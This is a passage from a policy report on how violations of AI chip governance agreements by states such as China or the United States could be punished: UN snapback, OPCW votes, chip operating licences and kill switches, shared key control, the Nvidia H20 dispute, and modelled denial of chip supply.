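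2. Any Council member can submit a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes within 30 days of the notification. A permanent member that wants the sanctions back can veto the resolution.
4. If no such resolution has passed after 30 days, the earlier sanctions apply again from midnight GMT.

Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only four Security Council members voted to keep sanctions lifted, so nobody needed to use a veto. A week later the Council rejected a Chinese and Russian proposal for a six-month extension, as UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2025) reported. The UN sanctions returned on 28 September, and the European Union restored its own the next day.

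Russia and China say the three European governments had no right to trigger snapback because they had not kept their own side of the deal. They also say that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, ending the Council's consideration of Iran's nuclear programme. According to Security Council Report (2026), the Europeans reply that only the paragraphs suspending sanctions expired.

This disagreement has practical effects because Russia and China are among Iran's most likely arms suppliers. An American ambassador accused Russia of giving Iran attack helicopters in January 2026 in breach of a restored resolution, according to the US government broadcaster VOA. The two countries have also obstructed supervision of the sanctions. In March 2026 they tried to block a discussion of the Council's Iran sanctions committee but lost the procedural vote 11 to two, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Six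 months later the committee still had no chair and no panel of experts, according to The National (2026). On 17 September Russia and China vetoed a renewal of the panel's mandate despite 11 votes in favour, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*.

Snapback therefore made the sanctions legally automatic, but a veto could still block their supervision. It also depended on other governments accepting the accuser's right to trigger it. In August 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal, the Trump administration tried to trigger snapback. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members rejected its right to do so, and the UN took no action.

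The permanent members wrote this procedure for Iran, and they would be less likely to accept one that applied to themselves. The United States and China could make a narrower version without the Council. If a chip agreement suspended some of their existing export controls, those controls could return automatically after a finding of tampering. This would spare each government a difficult decision, but it would mostly restore earlier restrictions rather than add a penalty.

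### Majority voting in the chemical weapons organisation

No member of the OPCW has a veto. Members try to decide by consensus, and when they can't, a two-thirds majority is enough. In June 2018, seven months after Russia closed the Syria investigation, members voted 82 to 24, over Russia's objection, to let the OPCW identify attackers itself. By February 2025 the new investigators had blamed the Syrian government for five attacks, according to Nonproliferation eLearning.

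In April 2021, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons penalized Syria by voting 87 to 15 to suspend its voting rights and bar it from holding office or joining the Executive Council, the 41-seat body that oversees compliance. They had never done this to a member before. Syria lost some status and influence, but at the end of 2024 inspectors still considered its declarations of chemical weapons incomplete. It did not promise to eliminate what remained until after Assad had fallen.

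Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council in November 2023, when Poland, Lithuania and Ukraine won the available places for eastern Europe. Because this was an election, members could reject Russia without proving that it had broken the convention. Russia kept its vote in the full conference of members. The defeat was embarrassing, but it evidently did not stop Russian troops from using chemical agents in Ukraine.

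The United States and Russia both missed the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their chemical weapons, and the United States did not finish until July 2023. The OPCW's members asked both for progress reports but imposed no penalty. That was reasonable, since neither government was hiding its delay, but it means the OPCW has yet to suspend the rights of a major power.

### If China tampered

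In an agreement between only the United States and China, no majority could outvote either country. Under the American–Soviet nuclear treaties, the parties discussed suspected violations in joint commissions that met in secret, and each judged the other's compliance, according to the Arms Control Association. The American president would probably decide on a penalty for China in the same way.

An agreement with more members could let a board find China in non-compliance by majority vote and suspend its rights. A suspension would hurt more than Syria's did if membership gave China access to chips it could not otherwise buy. But the board could not easily include Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips, because China does not accept Taiwan as a state and would probably refuse to join an agreement that included it. The members would need a separate arrangement with the Taiwanese government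 to cut off China's chip supply.

China could veto UN sanctions, but the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which supply it with chips and chipmaking equipment, could all restrict sales without the Security Council's approval. These countries therefore already have the legal power to punish China, and whether they would use it depends on how much they would lose by doing so. They would also have less left to withhold if China were already barred from buying the most advanced chips when inspectors discovered the tampering.

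### If the United States tampered

Punishing the United States would be harder. BIS, the courts or Congress could punish an American company that altered chips without permission. But if the government had ordered the tampering, perhaps for a secret military project, they might not learn of it or might approve. The contra case suggests that Congress can eventually stop a policy that no foreign body could, although it took several years and a domestic scandal.

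Other governments would find it difficult to cut off the United States' supply of AI chips. Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, is an American company, and the United States already has more AI computing power than any other country. Taiwan could stop TSMC from making chips for American customers, but those customers provide most of TSMC's revenue, and Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese attack. South Korea, which leads in the memory that AI chips need, hosts American troops.

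The Netherlands appears to have more leverage, because no other company makes an equivalent of ASML's most advanced machines. But ASML builds the light sources for those machines in San Diego, so the United States could retaliate by halting their production. The Dutch also depend on the United States for much of their defence. It is hard to imagine any of these governments acting alone, and each would have reason to wait for the others.

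European regulators can fine American companies that do business in Europe, which gives them some influence over a firm that helped with the tampering. The US government would probably treat such a fine as an attack. When the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 for abusing its position in online advertising, President Trump threatened a trade investigation that could have led to tariffs.

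China has the strongest motive to respond and depends less on American goodwill. It could resume whatever it had given up under the agreement or restrict the rare-earth minerals that American manufacturers need. Washington would probably describe either step as aggression by a rival, and American allies might believe it even if the finding of tampering was sound.

Shared control of operating licences could change this, because other governments could withhold the next licence from American chips. But the United States would have to agree to this in advance, and its companies could design unlocked chips if it later withdrew. In practice, nobody could impose a large penalty on the United States unless it had agreed to make itself vulnerable or its allies were willing to risk their own security.

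### Do powerful states pay in other ways?

Defenders of arms control can reply that great powers suffer for breaking rules even when no institution punishes them, because other countries trust them less, arm themselves and form coalitions against them. A veto can't prevent these responses, since they don't require a vote.

The clearest evidence comes from Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Finland and Sweden gave up their long-standing policies of staying outside military alliances and joined NATO. In 2025 NATO's members agreed to aim to spend 5 per cent of GDP on defence and security by 2035. These are serious consequences for Russia, but they followed a large war. Russia's earlier deployment of a missile banned by the INF Treaty had led to nothing comparable.

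China has also faced some consequences for its conduct in the South China Sea. In 2023 the Philippines gave American forces access to four more bases, and the next year it signed a defence agreement with Japan. But these steps came more than six years after the ruling, under a different Philippine president, and Chinese ships had been confronting Philippine boats in the meantime, so it would be wrong to attribute much of the response to China's rejection of the ruling alone.

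The main consequence for the United States has been distrust. The Arms Control Association observed that after American forces found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, most of the world trusted respected international bodies more than it trusted any single country. When the Biden administration tried to revive the Iran nuclear deal, Iran demanded a guarantee that no later president would abandon it again. The administration could not give one, and the talks failed. The United States had left the deal openly, and a government caught secretly breaking an agreement could expect at least as much suspicion in its next negotiation.

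In the earlier formula, these informal consequences add to L, the violator's further loss. But they are hard to predict, and a government may expect to persuade others that it did nothing wrong. The United States and China also distrust each other already, so each has less of the other's trust to lose. The American government probably has more to fear from its allies, who might become less willing to share technology or buy American chips. To buy elsewhere, though, they would first need a supplier that could make enough chips.

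## Disabling tampered chips automatically or remotely

Disabling a governed chip after someone tampered with it would avoid many of the obstacles to punishing powerful violators. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the penalty, no government would have to sacrifice trade to impose it, and it could take effect within days. The violator would lose the unregulated computing power it gained by tampering, but would keep any model it had already trained.

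Automatic disabling is meant to raise q, the probability of enforcement in the deterrence formula, almost to 1. Engineers have proposed building a tamper response into the hardware, making chips depend on licences that expire, or sending chips a command to stop.

### Tamper response

In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed a detailed design called FlexHEG, which would seal each AI chip, its memory and a small guard processor inside an enclosure that reacts to intrusion.

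1. Sensors check the enclosure continuously, for example by measuring the electrical resistance of a mesh in its walls. A battery keeps them running when the main power is off.
2. If the readings suggest an intrusion, or the battery also fails, the system erases the secret keys inside.
3. It then blows a large number of microscopic fuses on the AI chip, which disables the chip permanently.

Physical interference disables the chip almost immediately, so tampering is punished as soon as it is detected, and nobody has to hold a key or give an order. This design also punishes failed attempts, which inspectors might otherwise discover months later or not at all.

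Manufacturers have protected small cryptographic processors in this way for more than 20 years, and IBM sells one certified to the highest level of the US government's standard. AI chips are harder to enclose because they give off much more heat and need many fast connections to other chips. Petrie and colleagues did not know whether a state could defeat the best existing enclosures, or how much doing so would cost per chip. A follow-up report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), conceded that early versions might have to compromise on security. In April 2026, Ansari still judged that the design needed research and development.

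### Operating licences

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out how a chipmaker could use a firmware update to deliver a simple version of the operating licence that CNAS had proposed.

1. When the chip starts, it searches its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this particular chip and carries the regulator's digital signature, which only the holder of the regulator's private key can produce.
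3. If so, the chip marks the licence as used and adds the permitted amount of work to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The sample licence in Petrie's paper permits 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 gigahertz. The chip needs no internet connection, because its owner can request licences by email and carry them to the chip. If inspectors find tampering, the regulator stops issuing licences and the chip halts when its current licence runs out.

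Petrie thought that chipmakers could have this firmware check working within a year, even on some chips they had already sold, and that Nvidia's H100 appeared to have the necessary security features. But the check gives limited protection against an owner who can physically alter the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes building thousands of separate licence checks into the chip's circuits, each controlling a small function that the chip needs. Ten thousand of them would occupy about 0.5 per cent of an H100. Ansari classes this design as plausible but without a working prototype.

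A chip whose licence expires could be slowed rather than stopped. Under a RAND design that Ansari describes, the chip would fall back to 1 per cent of its normal performance, so a site with 100,000 chips would keep the computing power of about 1,000. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points to a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock some functions of their chips.

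### A direct off command

A command sent over a network would stop chips faster than an expiring licence. Whoever held the signing key could send it as soon as inspectors reported tampering, and each chip would stop when it arrived. But an owner who expected the command could disconnect the chips and run them indefinitely. Petrie chose expiring licences in the 2025 design because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, offline and in an unknown place. Chips that need licences eventually stop if communication fails.

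Companies already manage connected computers remotely, so an off command would be fairly easy to build if the chip's owner cooperated. A hostile owner could block the command by disconnecting the chip, so the system would also need some way to punish disconnection. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, suggests requiring new chips to prove their location before they will function. A chip that went offline would then eventually stop working, though this is another form of expiring permission. Ansari judges that remote disabling still needs technical research and that its political prospects are speculative.

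### How much computing a refused renewal leaves

Suppose a site receives 30-day licences for 100,000 governed chips on day 0. Inspectors find tampering on day 10, and the regulator immediately decides not to renew them. The chips can still run for another 20 days, which gives the violator 100,000 × 20 = 2 million chip-days of computing.

With 7-day licences, the site would have renewed on day 7 and have four days left. With 90-day licences, it would have 80 days left. The table also gives estimates of how much training the violator could do in that time, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 achieves.

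| Licence length | Days left after discovery on day 10 | Chip-days left | Training operations possible | Average chip-days left if discovery comes at a random time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 4 | 400,000 | 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 350,000 |
| 30 days | 20 | 2,000,000 | 6.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1,500,000 |
| 90 days | 80 | 8,000,000 | 2.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4,500,000 |

Even the weekly licence leaves a violator enough computation to train a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The 90-day licence leaves almost three times the 10<sup>26</sup> operations above which an American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a model. A violator already partway through a training run might have time to finish it.

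Stored licences would lengthen the delay. Petrie's 2024 design lets a chip hold several so that it does not stop unnecessarily, and one unused 30-day licence per chip would add 3 million chip-days in this example. A regulator could reduce the delay by requiring proof that the old licences had run out before issuing new ones. Power cuts would also shorten it, because in both of Petrie's designs a chip loses its remaining allowance when it is switched off.

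Slow decisions could matter more than long licences. If the regulator kept renewing the licences while officials argued about the evidence, each month would give the site another 3 million chip-days. A delay as long as the fifteen months the IAEA Board took over Iran would allow about 46 million chip-days, however short the licences were. The regulator could instead suspend renewals as soon as inspectors reported a problem, but then an innocent operator would lose the use of its chips until the inquiry ended.

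Shorter licences also mean more work for operators. The site would need about 5.2 million licences a year if each lasted a week, or 1.2 million if each lasted 30 days. Software could issue most of them, but sites that stay offline for security would need another way to receive them. Petrie suggests licences last at least several days so that operators have time to repair a broken connection. The FlexHEG proposal uses three months as an example and would let the authorities shorten or lengthen the interval as risks changed.

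### Chips that keep running anyway

All of this assumes that the licence check still works. Someone who has defeated a chip's other safeguards may have defeated that one too, in which case refusing to renew the licence would not disable the chip. Disabling is therefore least reliable against chips that have been tampered with.

Some tampering would not go this far. An operator might interfere with a chip's location reports but leave the licence check intact. Ansari also argues that altering thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible, even for a state. Ansari sees a more serious danger in a state planting a weakness during design or manufacture, which might affect an entire production run.

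Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect that a state would have to compromise many chips to break rules on training, but perhaps only one to copy a protected model out of the system. In either case, the state might leave most of its governed chips untouched, and those would still stop working when their licences expired.

If a country tampered with 100,000 of its million governed chips and the regulator refused to license the other 900,000, the country would lose nine times as much computing power as it had freed from the rules. This would be punitive in Iklé's sense, but also collective, since many of those 900,000 chips would belong to companies and universities that had not tampered with any.

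The threat would be weaker against a country with many ungoverned chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on governing freely downloadable AI models, notes that even if every new chip had these mechanisms, older chips without them would stay in use for a substantial period. A government that feared a shutdown would have good reason to keep its old chips and to buy or make others that nobody else could disable.

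Aarne and Petrie describe a more worrying case, in which an agreement makes chips enforce its rules automatically and one state secretly frees many of its own chips from them. The other states would still be bound by the rules built into their chips. If changing those rules required every member's signature, the violator could refuse to sign and prolong its advantage. They therefore think an agreement in which chips only help to verify compliance would probably be more stable, because the injured states could stop complying as soon as they detected a violation.

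### False alarms and innocent users

A tamper response can destroy a chip that nobody has attacked. Petrie and colleagues list a tolerable rate of false alarms as a requirement, but say the rate will depend on how engineers calibrate the sensors. If one enclosure in a thousand gave a false alarm each year, a 100,000-chip site would lose 100 chips a year. A fault that affected many enclosures at once, such as a cooling failure, could destroy far more.

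Mistakes with licences are easier to correct, because the regulator can issue a new licence the next day. They could still cause serious disruption. A company training a model can usually resume from a saved copy, but a hospital that relies on an AI service may need it immediately. Chips also lose their allowance when the power goes off, so a data centre that lost both its electricity and its connection to the regulator could not restart until someone delivered new licences.

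Aarne and Petrie suggest guaranteeing that some computing can continue whatever happens. Chips in small clusters could always run, and the authorities could permanently approve certain tasks, such as using a model they had already judged safe. The hospital could then continue to use an approved model during a shutdown. The violator would benefit from the same exemptions, so giving innocent users more protection would also weaken the penalty.

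### Who holds the keys

In the 2025 paper, Petrie warns that a thief could use the private key that signs licences to issue unlimited licences and bypass the off-switch completely, and that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips that depended on it. Petrie recommends storing keys in secure hardware, keeping backups in different places and using separate keys for different batches of chips. However, each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

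CNAS left open whether the manufacturer or a regulator would renew licences. Petrie argued in a 2024 paper that chipmakers should not decide, because fear of bad publicity might stop them from refusing a customer. They could still distribute licences that a regulator had approved. A chipmaker would still have considerable power because it signs the firmware that carries out the check. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model.

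Governments might also abuse keys they held legitimately. If the United States controlled the licences for chips in China, it could threaten to withhold them during a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan, even if China had not tampered with anything. Ansari points out that the IAEA has no comparable power to switch off reactors, because it works with the consent of its members.

### The H20 dispute

China has already accused an American chipmaker, Nvidia, of building hidden controls into its chips. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers and reduced its performance to satisfy American export rules. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* reported that in July 2025, after Washington had allowed sales to resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a backdoor (a hidden means of access). Nvidia said it did not.

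China published no evidence of a backdoor, but the suspicion had some basis in American politics. A member of Congress had proposed putting location trackers in Nvidia's chips to prevent smuggling, according to APH Networks' *Nvidia says its chips don’t have backdoors*. The Chip Security Act, which a bipartisan group introduced that May, would require tracking technology and leave open the possibility of remote kill switches later, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*.

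The week after the summons, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Reber wrote that the company's chips did not and should not have kill switches, which would be "a gift to hackers" and create a single point of failure. He compared a kill switch to a remote control for a car's parking brake that the dealer keeps. He also cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the American government introduced in 1993 with built-in access for itself. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it.

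These arguments are strong against a secret switch controlled by one party, but weaker against a licence check that buyers know about and can examine. This is why Petrie and colleagues wanted the FlexHEG design to be open source. An open design would not remove the danger of keys being stolen or destroyed, however. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to oppose kill switches, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government could turn off. Within weeks of the summons, Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

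CNAS suggested that the Commerce Department win chipmakers over by promising them access to export markets if they built in the security features. That would give Nvidia, but not Chinese customers, a reason to accept operating licences.

American pressure has since grown, mainly for better tracking. *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* (Kahan, 2026), a Hebrew-language article published by the Israeli news site ynet on 15 November, reported a congressman's claim that Nvidia had privately admitted it could track its AI chips, contrary to its public position. Legislation to require tracking and verification was advancing. Two weeks later, *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (PBS News, 2026) reported that a scandal surrounding Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was intensifying debate over whether the United States was doing enough to keep advanced chips from China.

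*Nvidia Tightens Security Ahead of Jensen Huang's Hearings* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that on 30 November, before Huang was due to face Congress, Nvidia announced a new national security team to assess the risks of its products and customers. The company also offers an optional monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence. None of these measures would let Nvidia or the American government switch off a chip, but Chinese officials may well see tracking as a step towards remote shutdown.

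### Shared control

Designers have tried to prevent abuse by dividing control among several governments. Petrie and colleagues would have the guard processor accept an update only if enough members of an agreed group had signed it, and a group could issue operating licences in the same way. If *n* governments hold keys and a licence needs *k* signatures, then *n* − *k* + 1 governments must refuse to sign before the chips stop. With five governments, the choices include these:

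| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals needed to stop the chips | Keys a thief needs to keep them running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

Requiring more signatures makes theft harder but makes it easier for a hostile government to shut down a rival's chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting any one of a group of major states issue a valid licence, so that all of them would have to agree before anyone's chips stopped. This would protect members against abuse, but it would also let a violator in the group license its own chips. The others could exclude the accused state's signature, but a friendly government could sign instead, much as Russia and China have used their vetoes to protect Syria.

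In an agreement between only the United States and China, a licence could require either one country's signature or both. If one were enough, each country could keep its own chips running after a violation. If both were required, either country could stop the other's chips by refusing to sign. Neither would be likely to accept the two-signature rule unless it trusted the other far more than it does now, or believed that its ability to retaliate in kind would protect its chips.

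Ansari rates shared control of training runs as speculative, with no prototype and no settled rule for when a signatory does not respond. That rule could determine whether the penalty is automatic. If silence counts as a refusal, chips will stop unless governments act to keep them running, but a cyberattack or a bureaucratic delay could also shut down a compliant country's chips. If silence counts as approval, chips will keep running until enough governments decide to punish the violator.

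A government would lose less by withholding a signature than by banning trade, so some governments might be more willing to withhold one. But China could retaliate against either, and a government that would not vote for sanctions because it feared losing Chinese business would have much the same reason to keep signing China's licences.

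## Refusing to supply more chips

Suppliers can refuse to sell a violator more chips even if it has defeated the licence checks on the ones it owns, since this penalty doesn't rely on anything in the violator's hardware. But the penalty is slow, because the violator loses only the chips it would have bought later.

### What suppliers could withhold

A country that makes some of its own chips may still need foreign memory, machines and maintenance, so suppliers could withhold these as well as finished processors.

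| What suppliers withhold | Main providers | Governments that matter most | When the violator feels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Nvidia, AMD and Google design them; TSMC makes most of them | United States, Taiwan | When it next wants to expand |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | When its stocks run out |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research | Netherlands, Japan, United States | When it next builds or upgrades a factory |
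| Spare parts and servicing | Mostly the machines' makers | Netherlands, Japan, United States | As machines wear out or break down |
| Cloud access | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and smaller firms that rent out chips | United States, and countries that host data centres | As soon as providers close its accounts |

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the AI chip supply chain with the nuclear trade. Many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three manufacturers, while each sensitive nuclear item has between six and 59. Ownership of the chips is also concentrated. Five American companies held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and four of them rent it out.

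How many governments must agree depends on how many sources the violator could turn to. The Dutch government can cut off extreme-ultraviolet machines by itself, and it has never licensed one for China. South Korea and the United States would both have to withhold high-bandwidth memory, because manufacturers in one country could replace some of the supply lost from the other. The United States can do much to cut off finished chips by itself, because its rules cover many that foreign factories make with American technology. It does not need the Taiwanese government's consent to forbid TSMC to supply a violator, but it would want Taiwan's help to find out whether anyone was disobeying the ban.

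Supplier countries take time to agree on restrictions, and the target can stock up in the meantime. The United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking tools to China in October 2022, but comparable Japanese and Dutch rules took effect only in July and September 2023. Chinese factories bought what they still could, and in the first half of 2024 they accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales. Chinese firms also stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before American controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that this was enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's.

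### Agreements that make supply the penalty

Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, an international AI agency would set standards for how countries regulate the largest training runs and check whether countries met them. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly restricts nuclear exports to countries without IAEA safeguards.

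The agreement would develop in four stages.

1. Governments set up a registry that records who owns each advanced chip. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start it.
2. Suppliers keep a record of who is responsible for each chip, and auditors make random checks. If a chip goes missing, its last recorded holder is responsible.
3. Members require security features in new chips, which could include location checks and remote enforcement.
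4. Members withhold chips from countries that stay outside the agency's system.

If a country returned to compliance, members could resume sales. The penalty would also be narrow, because these chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips. Belfield adds that a country cannot easily hoard them, since each generation is soon out of date. That is a fair point about processors, but Huawei has used stockpiled memory, so it does not apply to every component.

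A larger gap in the proposal is that members could not threaten to expel China for tampering if China never joined the agency. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, which would be refused chips from the start.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter system to stop anyone from training models above an agreed size. It draws on the nuclear regime, on the Chemical Weapons Convention and its implementing body, the OPCW, and on the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate export controls. The chemical convention is a useful precedent because it already restricts members' trade in certain chemicals with non-members. The proposed system would combine export controls with caps on how many chips anyone may produce, and would let regulators seize illicit chips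 or fine data centres. The paper does not assume that governments are ready to do any of this.

Supply controls are less common in such proposals than inspections. Of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, three include export controls on AI chips, two include production caps, and one would restrict outsiders' access to cloud computing.

### How quickly a violator falls behind

A small model shows when the loss of supply begins to hurt. Suppose the world has 1,000 units of AI computing power and the violator owns 100 of them. The world total doubles every year. After its suppliers cut it off, the violator makes 30 units a year at home and loses 10 per cent of its stock to breakdowns and retirement. Its stock each year is therefore

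**next year's stock = 0.9 × this year's stock + home production.**

After one year it has 90 + 30 = 120 units out of 2,000, or 6 per cent of the total. After two years it has 108 + 30 = 138 out of 4,000, or about 3.5 per cent. The result depends heavily on home production.

| Home production | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 4.5% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
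| 30 units every year | 10% | 6.0% | 3.5% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| 30 units, then doubling yearly | 10% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| 30 units, then tripling yearly | 10% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 5.6% | 11.0% |

If home production doubles each year, it keeps pace with the rest of the world, and the violator's share levels off at about 2.7 per cent. If production triples each year, the share starts to recover in the third year, and by the fifth the violator is in a better position than when it was caught. Suppliers might come close to the result in the first row if they also withheld parts and servicing, although a factory would probably decline over several years rather than stop at once.

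In the second row, the violator's share falls sharply, but its stock of computing power grows from 100 units to 138, so it can still do everything it could on the day inspectors caught it. Four months into the denial, about as long as a large training run might take, it would have roughly 106 units and still hold about 8.5 per cent of the total. A government that tampered to train one dangerous model would hardly notice the penalty before it had finished. Supply denial is therefore better at deterring a government that wants to remain a leading AI power for a decade, but only if the suppliers keep it up for years.

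In the model, the violator's share falls mainly because other countries' combined stock is growing, and a production cap would stop that growth. If the other countries held their stock at 900 units, a violator making 30 units a year would raise its share to about 12 per cent after one year and 13 per cent after two. The others would have to raise their own cap or stop the violator's factories before a refusal to sell it chips could make it fall behind.

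### China's measured position

Real estimates for China can replace most of these invented numbers. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines it by how many 8-bit operations a chip can perform compared with an Nvidia H100.

China's stock is hard to count because smugglers supplied much of it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first used evidence from the export side. It added up the chips that indictments and press investigations alleged had gone missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators probably detect about a quarter of all smuggling. The second used evidence from the Chinese side, multiplying the likely number of black-market sellers by how much each sold. The two methods gave medians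 of about 530,000 and 700,000. Combined, they gave 660,000, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Other estimates are of the same order. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Customs records also suggest substantial smuggling. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimated in *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. Belfield's 2024 remark that most assessments found diversion small and insignificant no longer holds.

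Epoch's median is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's, which implies that at the end of 2025 the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents and China about 1.9 million. Epoch expects Huawei to add 880,000 in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 23 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

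The table applies the model to those figures, as if every foreign supplier had cut China off at the end of 2025. It assumes that the world's stock also grows 2.5-fold a year, that Huawei makes one million H100-equivalents in 2027, and that China loses 10 per cent of its chips each year. The second row adds smuggling at Epoch's estimated rate for 2025, about 480,000 a year.

| China's share of world AI computing power | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
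|---|---|---|---|
| Home production only | 8.6% | 4.7% | 2.4% |
| Home production and smuggling | 8.6% | 5.6% | 3.1% |

These shares are rough and leave out smaller Chinese chip designers. But the decline is close to the one in the invented example, and smuggling at this rate slows the decline without preventing it.

Individual sites show the same gap. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had about 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That was 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 by early 2028. It also found that the capacity of the largest site has been doubling every seven months. If that continues, Horinger will have only about 2 per cent of the largest site's capacity in early 2028.

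Even so, at the H100's typical training speed, the computing power at Horinger today could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about five weeks. Huawei's weaker software would make this take longer, perhaps much longer. A site far behind the leader can therefore still be large enough to break an agreement that limits training.

### Have suppliers kept to a denial?

The United States has refused to sell China its best AI chips since October 2022, under presidents of both parties. It has been much less consistent about chips just below that level, and the H20 is the clearest example. By April 2025 China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents.

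That month the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20, which effectively stopped sales. Three months later the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume sales, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. Meanwhile, smugglers had moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China, according to a Financial Times investigation cited by Epoch.

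In the model, denying the violator chips for three months would reduce its share from 10 per cent to 8.8 per cent, and it could then buy enough chips to regain its original share.

In December 2025 President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a considerably stronger chip. BIS followed on 15 January 2026 with a rule that replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Gibson Dunn's *The Trump Administration’s New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements* (2026), a law firm's guide to the change, sets out the main conditions:

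- Exports of a chip model to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to American users.
- An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export.
- Exporters must certify that the sales will not delay American orders.
- A buyer that plans to rent out the chips must supply a list of its remote customers.

The chips also had to pass through the United States, where importers paid a 25 per cent tariff. The government therefore earns money from each sale and would lose that revenue if it blocked further sales. Gibson Dunn expected only a handful of companies to meet the conditions.

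In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Exports were low partly because the two governments' demands conflicted. Tom's Hardware reported that American rules required Chinese customers to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing told technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations. The following month the first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent. Each was understood to have American permission for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

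The licensing process was also under political pressure. Kessler had pushed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The New York Times found that the department had cleared one Beijing company to assemble H200 servers, though the company had empty offices and ties to a blacklisted firm (relayed in Times of AI's *NYT*, 2026). An agency that approves such a buyer might also be slow to cut off a customer that inspectors caught tampering.

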